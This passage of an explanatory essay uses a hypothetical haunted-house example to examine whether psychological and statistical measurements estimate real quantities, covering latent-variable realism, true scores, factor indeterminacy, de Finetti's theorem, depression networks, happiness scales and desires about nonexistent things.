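Psychologists estimate intelligence, extraversion and depression by fitting a model to what they can observe, much as the family does to estimate the ghost's mood. The people they study exist, but may not have any quantity beyond their answers and behaviour for the model to estimate.

### What makes an estimate right

Suppose a psychologist gives John and Jane an intelligence test, fits a model with a single latent variable, and concludes that John is more intelligent than Jane. Realists about intelligence hold that the variable stands for something that exists independently of the test. In their view, whether the conclusion is right depends on whether John has more of it than Jane, even if no one could find out.

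Operationalists hold that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, as the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed in 1927. On this view, "intelligence" names the score on a particular test. A psychologist could add up John's marks incorrectly, but with the correct score, she could not be wrong about his intelligence. Peterson, in *Methodological empiricism*, explains the popularity of realism in psychological measurement as a reaction to operationalism.

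Instrumentalists regard the latent variable as a tool for predicting or summarising data. They judge an estimate by its usefulness, for instance in predicting exam results, rather than by its truth. Constructivists regard the variable as a product of the human mind that need not exist apart from measurement. They can say how well an estimate fits the rest of a theory or the observations, but not that it matches John's actual level.

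Bas van Fraassen defended a more cautious position in *The Scientific Image* (1980). He calls a theory empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true, including things nobody ever observes. He argues that a scientist can accept a theory while believing only that it is empirically adequate. He still reads theories literally, so a claim about an unobservable quantity can be true or false. A psychologist can use the model without deciding whether John has more intelligence than Jane, or whether there is any such quantity. A family that accepted its repaired ghost model in this way would believe that 62% of nights are quiet and suspend judgement about the ghost.

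### The argument that the models presuppose realism

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that the standard use of latent variable models makes sense only on a realist view. They first distinguish two things called "latent variables". One is a symbol in the mathematics, and the other is a number that psychologists calculate for each person, usually a weighted sum of the person's answers. Psychologists call this sum an estimate. They don't give intelligence tests to estimate a mathematical symbol, so the sum has to be an estimate of something in the world.

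A latent variable cannot be the sum of the scores on a test, because the sum would then be an estimate of itself. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. For an operationalist, a and b make up one procedure and b and c make up another, so the two pairs measure different things. But the central assumption of a model with one latent variable is that all three questions measure the same thing. Operationalists would also struggle to explain adaptive testing, in which examiners give different questions to different people and place everyone on one scale.

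Borsboom and colleagues argue that instrumentalism is no better. If the sum is only a handy summary, psychologists have no principled reason to take its weights from a latent variable model rather than choose them another way.

In a *reflective* model, the latent variable determines the answers. Being dominant, for example, leads people to agree on a questionnaire that they would make a good military leader. In a *formative* model, the observations determine the latent variable. Socioeconomic status summarises income, education and neighbourhood, so a person's status rises because their salary does. Psychologists typically choose reflective models, which makes sense for dominance only if it exists before anyone fills in the questionnaire.

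The model gives a probability that John scored higher even though Jane is more intelligent. Borsboom and colleagues argue that this is possible only if there is a true ranking that can differ from the ranking by score. They quote the psychologist Samuel Messick: "One must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist". In other words, anyone who admits that they might be mistaken must believe that there is something to be mistaken about. The same applies to Bayesian statisticians, because the prior probabilities they assign to the possible values add up to 1, which means they are certain that the quantity has one of those values.

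An anti-realist could answer that "the model is true" means only "the model is empirically adequate". Borsboom and colleagues reply by describing two models that predict the same correlations between answers, one with a single latent variable and the other with two correlated ones. If truth meant only empirical adequacy, assuming either model would be the same as assuming the other, so a researcher could estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming there is only one.

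### How much the argument establishes

The argument concerns what psychologists assume when they use these models, and an assumption can be false. The family's model has the same features. Its prior probabilities for a happy and an unhappy ghost add up to 1, so the family is certain that the ghost is in one mood or the other. The family can also calculate that "the ghost was happy" will be wrong after 20% of quiet nights. None of this means that the ghost exists. Borsboom and colleagues accept that a good fit does not prove that a latent variable exists. They claim only that realism is the natural way to interpret the practice.

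Van Fraassen does not equate truth with empirical adequacy, so he can agree that the two models in the example make different claims and cannot both be true. A researcher can work out what follows from the model with two latent variables without believing that either variable exists. The example is therefore an objection to redefining "true" as "fits the data", but not to withholding belief.

We can also explain how a psychologist's measurement could be wrong without positing a hidden cause. Marsman, Borsboom and colleagues describe a definition of the ability to add as the number of all possible addition problems that a person can solve. A test contains only a sample of those problems, so John's score can be misleading, just as an opinion poll can. His ability has a true value, but that value summarises his behaviour rather than causing it. This approach works well for arithmetic, where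 it is clear which problems to include, but less well for depression, where someone has to decide which experiences count.

Recent critics question whether the data concern the person's mind. Uher (2025) points out that statistical methods analyse how data relate to one another, whatever the data mean. Jan Ketil Arnulf and two colleagues, writing in the collection *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement* (2025), suggest that "psychometric" data may instead measure "lingometrics". People can give similar answers to two questions because the questions mean nearly the same thing. A person who says "I try to control others" but denies wanting power over others comes close to contradicting themselves, so a correlation between those two answers is weak evidence for a trait of dominance.

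Even if something does lie behind the answers, the model's fit may not show what kind of thing it is. Personality researchers usually describe people by their positions on five continuous factors, such as extraversion. Borsboom and colleagues note that a model with six distinct types of people would predict the same averages and correlations. Those averages and correlations alone therefore can't show whether people differ in degree or in kind.

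### Differences among people and causes within one person

Borsboom and colleagues are realists about latent variables, but they deny that a standard model supports what most people would say about Einstein, that his intelligence helped him discover that E = mc². Researchers usually test many people once and explain why some score higher than others. Suppose that people at John's level of intelligence have a 0.7 probability of answering a question correctly. This could mean that John himself has a 70% chance, or that 70% of people at his level would always get the question right and the other 30% never would. The model is equally consistent with both readings, and on the second, chance plays no part in whether John answers correctly.

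They imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries a few rules, sees that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writes 13. A full account would include perception, memory and insight, but not a separate thing called general intelligence. Einstein would have failed the test if he had been as intelligent as a fruit fly, but this only compares people with fruit flies.

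Height, by contrast, explains both differences among people and changes in one person. Einstein could reach a higher shelf by wearing platform shoes, and a taller person could reach it too. Researchers would have to test the same person repeatedly to show that a psychological quantity behaves like this. Borsboom and colleagues report simulations by Peter Molenaar and others in which different people's answers over time followed different models, some with one latent variable and some with more. A simple model with one or two latent variables still fitted the whole group excellently at any single time.

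The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each person. In *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom (2015) credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind the use of latent variable models. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to help a particular person, because if a latent variable only describes how people in a population differ, there may be nothing inside any one of them to raise or lower. Mood is a promising exception, since Borsboom and colleagues suggest that a person's mood might vary over time along the same dimension on which people differ from one another in mood.

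### Depression as a hidden cause or a network

Psychologists have traditionally treated depression as the hidden cause of symptoms such as poor sleep, loss of energy and low self-esteem. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* traces this idea to infectious diseases. A measles infection causes the symptoms of measles, so doctors use the symptoms to detect the infection. On the rival view, the symptoms of depression cause one another, with no hidden common cause. Poor sleep causes tiredness, which lowers self-esteem, and low self-esteem leads to brooding, which makes sleep worse. "Depression" is then a name for the network of symptoms or for a state of that network.

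A simple version of each model shows how they differ. Let xᵢ be +1 if a person has symptom i and −1 if not, and let δᵢ represent how common the symptom is in general. In the hidden-cause model, each person has a level of depression θ, and

P(x | θ) = ∏ᵢ exp(xᵢ(θ + δᵢ)) / [exp(θ + δᵢ) + exp(−(θ + δᵢ))]

A higher θ makes every symptom more probable. The probabilities multiply because, among people with the same θ, having one symptom doesn't affect the chance of having another. Statisticians call this local independence. The network model has no θ:

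P(x) = (1/Z) exp(Σᵢ xᵢδᵢ + ½(Σᵢ xᵢ)²)

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The squared sum is larger when symptoms agree, so each symptom makes the others more likely to match it. Physicists devised this model for magnets, in which neighbouring particles tend to line up.

With two symptoms and both δs equal to 0, the squared term gives a weight of e² (about 7.39) each to having both symptoms and having neither, and a weight of 1 each to having only the first and having only the second. The four weights add up to about 16.8, so the probabilities are 44% for both, 44% for neither, and 6% for each symptom alone.

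Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, show that a hidden-cause model can produce exactly the same probabilities. The proof depends on an identity that the mathematician Mark Kac used for the magnet model. For any number s,

exp(s²/2) = ∫ exp(sθ − θ²/2) / √(2π) dθ

If s is the sum of the xᵢ, the left side is the term that makes the symptoms influence one another. The right side has s multiplied by a new variable θ instead of s squared. Substituting the right side into the network model turns the exponent into Σᵢ xᵢ(θ + δᵢ), plus a term that does not involve the symptoms. The exponential then splits into one factor for each symptom, as in the hidden-cause model, and the rest becomes the distribution of θ in the population. The two models are therefore equivalent for that distribution of θ, but not for every distribution.

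*Network Psychometrics* (2016) also explains that the result extends to networks whose links differ in strength, though the equivalent hidden-cause model may then need several latent variables. Kruis and Maris add a third mechanism that produces the same probabilities. Symptoms that are independent in the general population can be correlated in a sample if people's inclusion depended on their combination of symptoms. These results help explain why both approaches have succeeded with the same questionnaires. Answers to the Beck Depression Inventory fit models with a few latent factors, and a network also describes data on depressive symptoms accurately.

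Kruis and Maris conclude that these are one model with three interpretations. The interpretations do give the same probabilities, but they imply different effects if someone intervenes. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* gives the example of a treatment for insomnia. In the network, better sleep should improve the symptoms linked to it, especially the closest ones. In the hidden-cause model, treating insomnia alone should leave the other symptoms unchanged, just as lining the family's walls with felt stops the knocks but doesn't change the ghost's mood. If the treatment also reduced the depression, each symptom should improve in proportion to how strongly it depends on depression, which differs from the pattern in the network.

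Trials of this kind are informative but hard to interpret, because sleeping pills may affect energy and concentration directly, and improvements may take weeks to spread through a network. A result that fits neither pattern would not be surprising, because depression could be partly a hidden cause and partly a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* also uses interventions to separate hypotheses that observations alone cannot.

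Questionnaires can also provide some evidence. Every network has an equivalent hidden-cause model, but often an implausible one. *Latent Variable Models and Networks* describes a network of four symptoms with two of the six possible links missing. Its equivalent has three latent variables, whose effects on the symptoms must satisfy complicated constraints that no psychologist would have proposed. It is more useful to compare a network with few links to a model with a single hidden cause, because the two make different predictions. With a single hidden cause, two symptoms remain correlated even among people who match on all the other symptoms, because those symptoms are imperfect measures of the cause. In a network, two symptoms without a direct link are independent among such people. The paper bases a statistical test on differences like these.

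Defenders of latent variables can reply without appealing to model fit. *Modeling Psychological Attributes in Psychology* argues that network researchers already group some symptoms under depression and leave others out, presumably because the grouped symptoms have something in common. Describing how the symptoms affect one another does not show that depression is nothing more than those effects. It is fair to ask what the symptoms have in common, but the answer could be that they reinforce one another. In their review *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks*, Kistermann, Marsman and colleagues (2026) treat the two kinds of model as complementary. They urge researchers to distinguish statistical models from theories of the phenomenon and to collect more data on individuals over time.

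If depression is a hidden cause of symptoms, a patient's questionnaire score estimates a level that she actually has. If it is a network of symptoms, there are true values for whether she sleeps badly and how strongly poor sleep affects her energy, but there need not be a separate level of depression for her score to estimate. She could still be depressed, because her symptoms could be keeping one another going.

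### Average happiness

Few people doubt that someone can be happier on one day than on another. Economists disagree about whether survey answers can measure how much happier, and therefore about whether the answers can be used to compare average happiness. Surveys often ask people whether they are "very happy", "pretty happy" or "not too happy". Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that such answers almost never show which of two groups is happier on average. The answers rank people by happiness, but an average also depends on how far apart they are.

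Bond and Lang (2016), an earlier draft of the paper, has an example with two groups:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Very happy | 20% | 28% |
| Pretty happy | 60% | 53% |
| Not too happy | 20% | 19% |

Group B looks happier. Economists commonly assume that happiness is normally distributed in each group, and that people in both groups use the same two cut-offs between answers. If we set the cut-offs at 0 and 1, group A has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.594, and group B has a mean of 0.601 and a standard deviation of 0.685. Group B is happier on average, but its happiness is also more spread out, so it has more people at the very bottom.

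We can now replace each person's happiness x with −e^(−2x), which keeps everyone in the same order and changes nobody's answer. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of −e^(−cx) is −exp(−cμ + ½c²σ²). With c = 2, the average is about −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so group A is now happier on average. The new scale stretches the distances between unhappy people. A step from 0 to 1 counts for about 7.4 times as much as a step from 1 to 2, which gives more weight to the unhappiest people in group B.

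Bond and Lang prove that if the two distributions have the same general shape, such as normal, but different spreads, some rescaling always reverses the order of their averages. In large samples, the estimated spreads will almost never be exactly equal. Their empirical companion to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* retests nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of these findings follows from the answers alone, and the standard results reverse under rescalings that Bond and Lang consider plausible.

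Vendrik and a co-author, however, conclude that such reversals are impossible or implausible for almost all the variables that researchers care about. In the example above, group B stays ahead until c reaches about 1.75, where a step from 0 to 1 counts nearly six times as much as a step from 1 to 2. Someone who thinks that people space their answers fairly evenly can reject such a scale. Le-Yu Chen and colleagues proposed in 2022 that researchers compare medians instead. A rescaling that preserves order cannot change who is in the middle, so group B's median stays higher on every such scale, provided the original assumption about the shape of the distributions was right.

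Researchers could also tie the scale to an outcome they can count, such as suicide. Bond and Lang object that different outcomes could give different rankings, and ask why researchers would not then study the outcomes directly.

Bond and Lang's argument works whether or not there is a correct scale of happiness. If there is one but nobody knows it, then group A or group B really is happier on average (unless they tie), but we can't tell which from the survey answers. Replies that appeal to plausible spacing between levels of happiness are most persuasive in this case. If happiness has only an order, one person can still be happier than another, but neither group has a true average. No spacing is then correct, and choosing a scale amounts to deciding how much weight the unhappiest people should get.

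### Measurement without true values

Some metrologists do without true values even in physical measurement, as JCGM acknowledges. One reason is practical. The traditional approach defines the error in a measurement as the measured value minus the true value. Since nobody can know the true value, the error is also unknowable, and a laboratory cannot use the error to check its work.

Laboratories can check whether their results are compatible without mentioning a true mass. Suppose two laboratories weigh the same body and get 152.03 and 152.08 grams, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.02 grams. The results differ by 0.05 grams, and the standard uncertainty of the difference is √(0.02² + 0.02²), or about 0.028 grams. If the laboratories have agreed to accept differences of up to twice that uncertainty, about 0.057 grams, their results are compatible.

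Metrologists have not settled how to treat true values. In 2021 BIPM, the international bureau for units of measurement, published a draft of a new edition of the metrology vocabulary that revises the treatment of true value, error and uncertainty together. In 2023 an official introduction to measurement uncertainty brought back the older idea by defining uncertainty in terms of doubt about a true value.

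Metrologists who drop the concept of a true value are still weighing a body that everyone agrees exists. Compatible results alone would not protect the family from error, because an aunt and an uncle could listen from different rooms, apply the same model, and arrive at compatible probabilities for the ghost's mood every night in both versions of the house.

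## Values the mathematics supplies whether or not the thing exists

As the family records more nights, its estimates may settle towards a fixed number. Statisticians can define several such numbers for any house that makes a noise, haunted or not, so the family can't conclude from the number that it has found the true value it was looking for, or that its house has a ghost.

### The true score of a pair of blocks

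Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave classical test theory, the most widely used theory of psychological measurement, its standard form in 1968. They defined a person's true score on a test as the expected value of the observed score, which is the average the person would get over endless repetitions of the test. If X is the observed score, t the true score and e the error, then

t = E(X) and e = X − t

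The errors average out to 0 because of how Lord and Novick defined them, so nobody has to discover this by experiment.

A form of divination shows how little a true score requires. In Taiwan, people put questions to gods and ancestors with *poe*, a pair of crescent-shaped blocks that are flat on one side and rounded on the other. The petitioner proposes an answer and drops the blocks on the floor. If one lands flat side up and the other rounded side up, the ancestor agrees. Otherwise the petitioner rephrases the answer and tries again. Jordan works out the odds in *Taiwanese Poe Divination*. If each block is equally likely to land either way, half of all throws are favourable. Confirmation normally takes three favourable throws in a row, and the probability of that is (1/2)³, or 1/8. A petitioner therefore needs eight versions of the answer on average, although nearly half get confirmation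 within five.

If we score a favourable throw as 1 and any other throw as 0, the true score of a fair pair is 0.5. Anyone could estimate it by throwing the blocks without asking a question. *Divination*, a chapter of Jordan's book about the village of Bǎo'ān, notes that the chances probably depend on the height of the drop, the evenness of the floor and the wear on the blocks, since bamboo ones become pitted with age. Suppose each block in an old pair lands rounded side up 70% of the time. The chance of a favourable throw is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and the chance of three in a row is about 0.074. The average number of formulations rises from 8 to about 13.5, and a family might attribute the increase to its ancestors rather than to the worn blocks.

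If ancestors really do guide the blocks, the long-run share of favourable throws could also be 0.42. It would then depend on what the ancestors think and what people ask them. The definition of a true score covers both cases and doesn't distinguish between them.

Jordan found that villagers understood the odds while believing that the gods controlled the blocks. One evening in Bǎo'ān, a ritual was due to end when the gods had finished eating. The elder throwing the blocks wanted to prolong it because he hoped a god would descend and choose a new spirit medium. He worded his questions so that only a very long run of favourable throws would count as a yes. Another elder eventually took his offerings home in disgust, complaining that nobody could get a yes to such questions. If the required run was ten throws, each attempt with fair blocks had a 1 in 1,024 chance of a yes, whether or not the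 gods had finished eating. This procedure also has a true score, which reflects the elder's rule.

When answers conflict, the villagers usually accept the most recent one, whereas a test theorist would average them, treating each throw as a true score plus an error.

The theory fits blocks better than people. In his doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement* (2003), Borsboom observes that repeated throws of dice would roughly meet its assumptions, but people who take the same test repeatedly remember their answers, learn and get tired. Lord and Novick therefore borrowed a thought experiment from the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. In it, we ask a Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, wash his brain to remove any effect of the question, and ask him again, many times over. His true score is the proportion of times he says yes.

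Borsboom points out that every test has a true score on this definition. He imagines one that asks people whether they would like to be a military leader, whether they are over six feet tall, and what the answer to a sum is. The examiner adds up the marks and multiplies the total by the number of letters in the person's name. The resulting scores would probably be highly reliable, meaning that people's true scores would vary far more than their errors, but they would presumably measure nothing of interest. A test can therefore have a true score without being valid, since Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh argue in *Validity and Truth* that a test is valid for an attribute only if its scores measure that attribute.

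A true score can differ from the actual value even when an actual value exists. Borsboom adapts an example from Lord and Novick about Alzheimer's disease, which at the time only an autopsy could confirm. Suppose having the disease is coded as 1 and not having it as 0, and doctors correctly diagnose 80% of patients with the disease and correctly clear 70% of those without it. A patient with the disease then has a true score of 0.80 and a patient without it has a true score of 0.30, although their actual values are 1 and 0.

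The true score of a single night depends on what we let vary when we imagine repeating it. If a quiet night scores 1 and a night of knocks scores 0, last night's true score is its average score over these imaginary repetitions. Borsboom complains that Lord and Novick never specify what should vary between them. In version A, where the pipes cause the knocks, the true score is 0.8 if the pipes were warm and we keep them warm in every repetition, but 0.62 if we let their temperature vary as usual. In version B, where timbers, wind and mice make the noise, it is 0.62 if we let all of these vary, but perhaps exactly 1 or 0 if we hold every gust and mouse in place. All of these are proper expected values. Choosing one requires a view about what matters in the house, which the theory doesn't provide.

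Borsboom concludes that a true score is best understood as a disposition, meaning how someone would respond in an imaginary series of tests. Pairs of blocks and noisy houses have dispositions too, so the family can say that its house has a true score for quietness, but it would be wrong to assume that the score belongs to the ghost.

### The best value in a false model

The family's own model contains a number that looks more like a fact about the ghost. Let q be the share of nights on which it is happy. If we keep the family's chances of a quiet night at 0.8 with a happy ghost and 0.2 with an unhappy one, the model's overall chance of a quiet night is

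0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

The usual way to estimate q is maximum likelihood, which selects the value that would have made the observed record most probable. If the model is correct, the estimate approaches the true q as the record grows. If the model is false, the estimate generally still approaches a definite value. Halbert White (1982), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, is the standard source for the exact conditions, and lecture notes from Stanford University sketch the reasoning. Let g be the actual distribution of nights and f the model's distribution for a given q. Over a long record, maximum likelihood selects the q with the highest average value of log f(X) on nights drawn from g, and

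E[log f(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second, D, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the actual ones. It is never negative and is 0 only when the two distributions match. The estimate therefore approaches the q that makes the divergence smallest. Shalizi, a statistician who reviewed White's later book on the subject, describes this as convergence to "the best approximation to the truth" instead of to the truth.

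With 62% quiet nights, the estimate converges to q = 0.7, the figure in the family's repaired model, and the divergence is 0 in both versions of the house. In version A, 0.7 is also how often the pipes are warm, but in version B it is only the share of quiet nights rescaled, (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.6. The family could multiply 0.7 by the 10 it assigns to a happy ghost and conclude that the ghost's moods have been worth 7 a night on average, but in version B no night had a mood worth 10 or 0.

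In either version, more data make the estimate more precise. The standard error of q falls from about 0.026 after 1,000 nights to about 0.0026 after 100,000. Shalizi notes that estimates often follow the usual bell-shaped distribution even when the model is badly wrong, so the family might also report a respectable margin of error with many other false models. A narrow margin shows that they have measured well how quiet the house is, but it is not evidence that any of the nights were happy.

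Data can sometimes show that a model is false. Suppose 90% of nights are quiet. Matching this would require q = 0.7 / 0.6, or about 1.17, but a share can't exceed 1. The estimate is therefore q = 1, where the model predicts quiet on 80% of nights. The divergence there is about 0.037, compared with 0.081 at q = 0.9, and no permitted value of q reduces it to 0. Over 1,000 nights, the model predicts about 800 quiet ones, but the family would hear about 900, a difference of nearly eight standard deviations.

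They would know that something in the model was wrong, but not what. They could decide that a happy ghost is quiet on 95% of nights instead of 80%, which changes the formula to 0.2 + 0.75q and brings the estimate back to a possible value of about 0.93. The misfit shows that at least one of the model's assumptions is false, and the ghost's existence is only one of those assumptions.

Even when every object in a model exists, the best-fitting value can also describe none of them. Suppose half the houses in a village average 10 knocks a night and the other half average 30. If a standard model of counts assumes a single rate for every house, its estimate of that rate will converge to 20. This estimate is useful for predicting the village's total, but no house has a rate of 20.

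### Two moods that fit the same readings

So far the family has been recording only noise. Suppose they now record three things each night: how quiet the walls are, how warm the stairs are, and how calm the dog is. They put each reading on a scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and assume that a single mood lies behind all three. In the common factor model, which psychologists use for intelligence and personality, each reading is

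reading = loading × mood + error

where the mood also has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the errors are unrelated to the mood and to one another. The loading is the correlation between the reading and the mood. If all three loadings are 0.5, any two readings have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

Even if the family knew the loadings exactly, the readings would not determine the mood, because the model has four unknowns (the mood and three errors) and only three readings. Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, traces this problem to Edwin Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence. Wilson pointed out that more than one set of scores could serve as Spearman's general factor.

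With these loadings, the best estimate of the mood is simply the average of the three readings. Its variance is only 0.5, so the average can't itself be the mood, which has a variance of 1. But we can construct a variable that meets every requirement by adding a random part. Let a be the average and s a random number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, unrelated to the readings. Then both of these qualify:

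mood 1 = a + √0.5 × s

mood 2 = a − √0.5 × s

Both versions of the ghost's mood have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with every reading, and both leave errors that are uncorrelated with one another. Yet the correlation between the two versions is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The value of s could have come from a random number generator. If s is 1 on a night when the readings average 0.4, the ghost's mood is 1.11 on the first version, which is unusually happy, and −0.31 on the second, which is slightly unhappy.

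In 1955 Louis Guttman gave a general measure of how far two such sets of scores can diverge. If R² is the share of the factor's variance that the readings can predict, the lowest possible correlation between two valid sets of scores is 2R² − 1. When n readings all have loadings of 0.5, R² works out to n / (n + 3), which gives the following:

| Readings | R² | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
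| 12 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 27 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 297 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

*How does the elimination of group mean-differences affect factor score determinacy?* (2023) recommends that estimated scores share at least 50% of their variance with the factor, and calls 80% or 90% a more reasonable standard. As the table shows, 50% is a weak standard because it still allows two valid versions of the mood to be uncorrelated. Peeters suggests that the factor model may not suit traditional surveys of behaviour, but works well with very large numbers of measurements.

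Statisticians disagree about how much of this is merely uncertainty. David Bartholomew argued in the 1980s that the readings leave a range of possible values for the factor, which researchers can deal with by reporting the range. Michael Maraun replied in 1996 that the problem lies in the many different variables that satisfy the model, and Peeters agrees that reporting the range does not remove it. Bartholomew's answer seems adequate if a person has a particular level of intelligence that the test measures imperfectly. One value in the range is then correct, and the constructed alternatives are wrong even though the data can't rule them out. But this assumes that the factor exists, so it gives no reason to believe that one of the ghost's two moods is the right one.

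The mathematician H. T. H. Piaggio showed in the 1930s that the arbitrary part disappears as the number of tests grows without limit, provided that the new tests fit the same model, so all the valid versions then agree. With 297 readings of the house, the family would have a nearly unique value for the mood each night. However, the average of the readings would almost completely determine that value, and noises and temperatures can have a definite average even in a house where nobody is happy or unhappy.

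### A parameter from forecasts alone

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed that a parameter can appear in someone's reasoning even if they have opinions only about things they can observe. Suppose a cousin won't discuss the ghost or the pipes and gives probabilities only for quiet and noisy nights. She thinks the order of the nights makes no difference, so quiet, quiet, noisy is as probable as noisy, quiet, quiet. Statisticians call such a sequence exchangeable. By de Finetti's theorem, if she would say the same about any number of nights, her probabilities must match those of someone who believes that every night has the same unknown chance θ of being quiet, independently of the other nights. Her probabilities also determine how probable this person must consider each value of θ.

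For k quiet nights and n − k noisy ones in a particular order, the formula is

P = ∫ θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dF(θ)

where F is the distribution of opinion about θ. For example, say the cousin's rule is to add 1 to the number of quiet nights so far, add 2 to the total number of nights, and divide the first by the second. She gives the first night a probability of 1/2 of being quiet. If it is quiet, she gives the second 2/3, so the probability that both are quiet is 1/3. These are the forecasts of someone who considers every value of θ between 0 and 1 equally probable. After 62 quiet nights in 100, both of them give the next night a probability of 63/102, or about 0.62.

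One machine picks a number θ at random between 0 and 1, stores it, and makes each night quiet with that probability. Another has an urn with one white ball and one black ball. Each night it draws a ball, makes the night quiet if the ball is white, and puts the ball back with another of the same colour. Any given sequence of nights is as probable with one machine as with the other. The share of quiet nights settles towards a limit in both cases. The first machine stores that limit from the start, but the urn's limit develops from the chance results of the early draws, so nobody could find it by opening the urn on the first evening. The cousin's forecasts fit both machines, so they don't commit her to a value of θ that already exists.

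A Bayesian who considers the nights exchangeable can treat the prior on θ as a compact way to write down forecasts. Such a prior does not presuppose realism, contrary to the claim in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*. A realist might ask why anyone would consider the nights exchangeable unless they believed that something in the house stayed the same. That belief is often the reason, and a good one, but de Finetti's theorem does not require it. De Finetti held that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief and that there are no objective chances for them to match.

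The theorem does not apply if quiet nights come in weekly clusters, because then the order makes a difference. It can also fail for a fixed number of nights. If exactly one of two nights will be quiet and the cousin has no idea which, the order makes no difference to her, but no distribution for θ reproduces her forecasts, because independent nights with an unknown θ would always leave some chance that both were quiet or both noisy.

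More importantly, θ is the chance or long-run share of quiet nights, but the family wants to know about happy ones. To get from θ = 0.62 to q = 0.7, they need the 0.8 and 0.2 from their model, which don't come from de Finetti's theorem. The cousin could make all the same forecasts without having heard of the ghost.

### What a new instrument or an experiment could show

Realists can reply that the family can do more than these results suggest. A hypothesis about a hidden cause has consequences for observations the family has not yet made, as well as for its record of quiet and noisy nights. Borsboom makes this point when he contrasts latent variables with true scores. A psychologist can claim that completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 measures intelligence and that saying "I like to go to parties" does not, and this claim leads to predictions about which answers will correlate. The claim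 that a test has a true score leads to no predictions, because every test has one.

The family could look for a second sign of whatever is causing the knocks. Suppose the pipes run under the kitchen floor, and the floor feels warm on 90% of nights when the pipes are warm and 10% of nights when they are cold. The floor is then warm on 66% of nights in both versions. In version A, the pipes affect both the floor and the noise, so about 510 nights in 1,000 should be quiet with a warm floor (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.51). In version B, the pipes have no effect on the noise, so the figure should be about 409 (0.62 × 0.66), a difference the family could easily detect.

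Several new signs would allow a stricter test. With four yes-or-no signs, a two-state model has nine adjustable numbers but must match fifteen independent proportions in the record. The model could therefore fail to fit, which was impossible with a single sign whose frequency lay between 0.2 and 0.8.

An experiment would be quicker. If the family runs the boiler all night to keep the pipes warm, about 80 nights in 100 should be quiet in version A, compared with the usual 62 in version B. A difference of 18 nights would be hard to attribute to chance. The experiment also shows why q = 0.7 has a better claim to be a fact in version A, where it is the share of nights on which something is in a state that the family can change and can detect in other ways.

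These checks answer the sceptic's claim that the hidden variable can only summarise the record. They establish much less about the ghost, because the same results would support any two-state cause that warmed the floor and responded to the boiler. The family believes that a candle in the window cheers the ghost up, and testing that belief would bear more directly on what they care about. If a candle raises the chance of a happy ghost from 0.7 to 0.8, then 68% of candlelit nights should be quiet instead of 62%, and a couple of thousand nights, half of them with candles, would probably reveal the difference. Even then, the candle might simply have warmed a pipe. The hidden state would be evidence of happiness only if it responded to the sorts of things that please and upset people, such as a grandchild's visit or an insult, when nothing else in the house could explain the change.

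## Defining utility over something that may not exist

The family wants the ghost to be happy, but there is no ghost. Their wish might then be fulfilled, frustrated, or void, like a bet on a race that never took place. It helps to know which before judging how good or bad the outcome is.

### Fulfilled, frustrated or void

Philosophers usually treat a desire as an attitude towards a proposition. On this standard view, set out in *Desire and Satisfaction* (Shaw, 2020), a desire is satisfied if the proposition is true and frustrated otherwise. Whether the family's wish is satisfied then depends on its wording. If there are no ghosts, "The ghost is happy" is false on Russell's analysis, so a wish for that would be frustrated every night. "All ghosts are happy" would be vacuously true, so a wish for that would be satisfied every night without any effort. Neither result seems right for a child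 who wants Santa Claus to have a nice Christmas.

The Santa example comes from Richard Chappell's *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), which discusses Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley's *Desires* (2008). McDaniel and Bradley argue that a desire relates a person to two propositions, an object and a condition. If the condition holds, the desire is satisfied or frustrated in the usual way. If it fails, the desire is cancelled, and the question of whether the person got what they wanted doesn't arise. They compare this to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if its condition fails, and to Strawson's view of "The king of France is wise".

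A reader of Wentworth's essay gave a similar reply to his puzzle. The reader wants ghosts to be happy if there are any, and points out that someone can want this while believing there are none. The object of the family's wish would be that the ghost is happy, and its condition would be that there is a ghost. If there is no ghost, the wish would be cancelled.

A wish for two things can look like a conditional wish. Someone who says they want tea on condition that there is sugar probably just wants sweet tea, and running out of sugar thwarts that desire. Chappell's test is whether going without is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. If the family mainly wanted the dead to be at peace, they could learn that there was no ghost and feel that nothing was missing. If they wanted their grandmother's company, they would be disappointed, because they had wanted the ghost to exist as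 well as to be happy.

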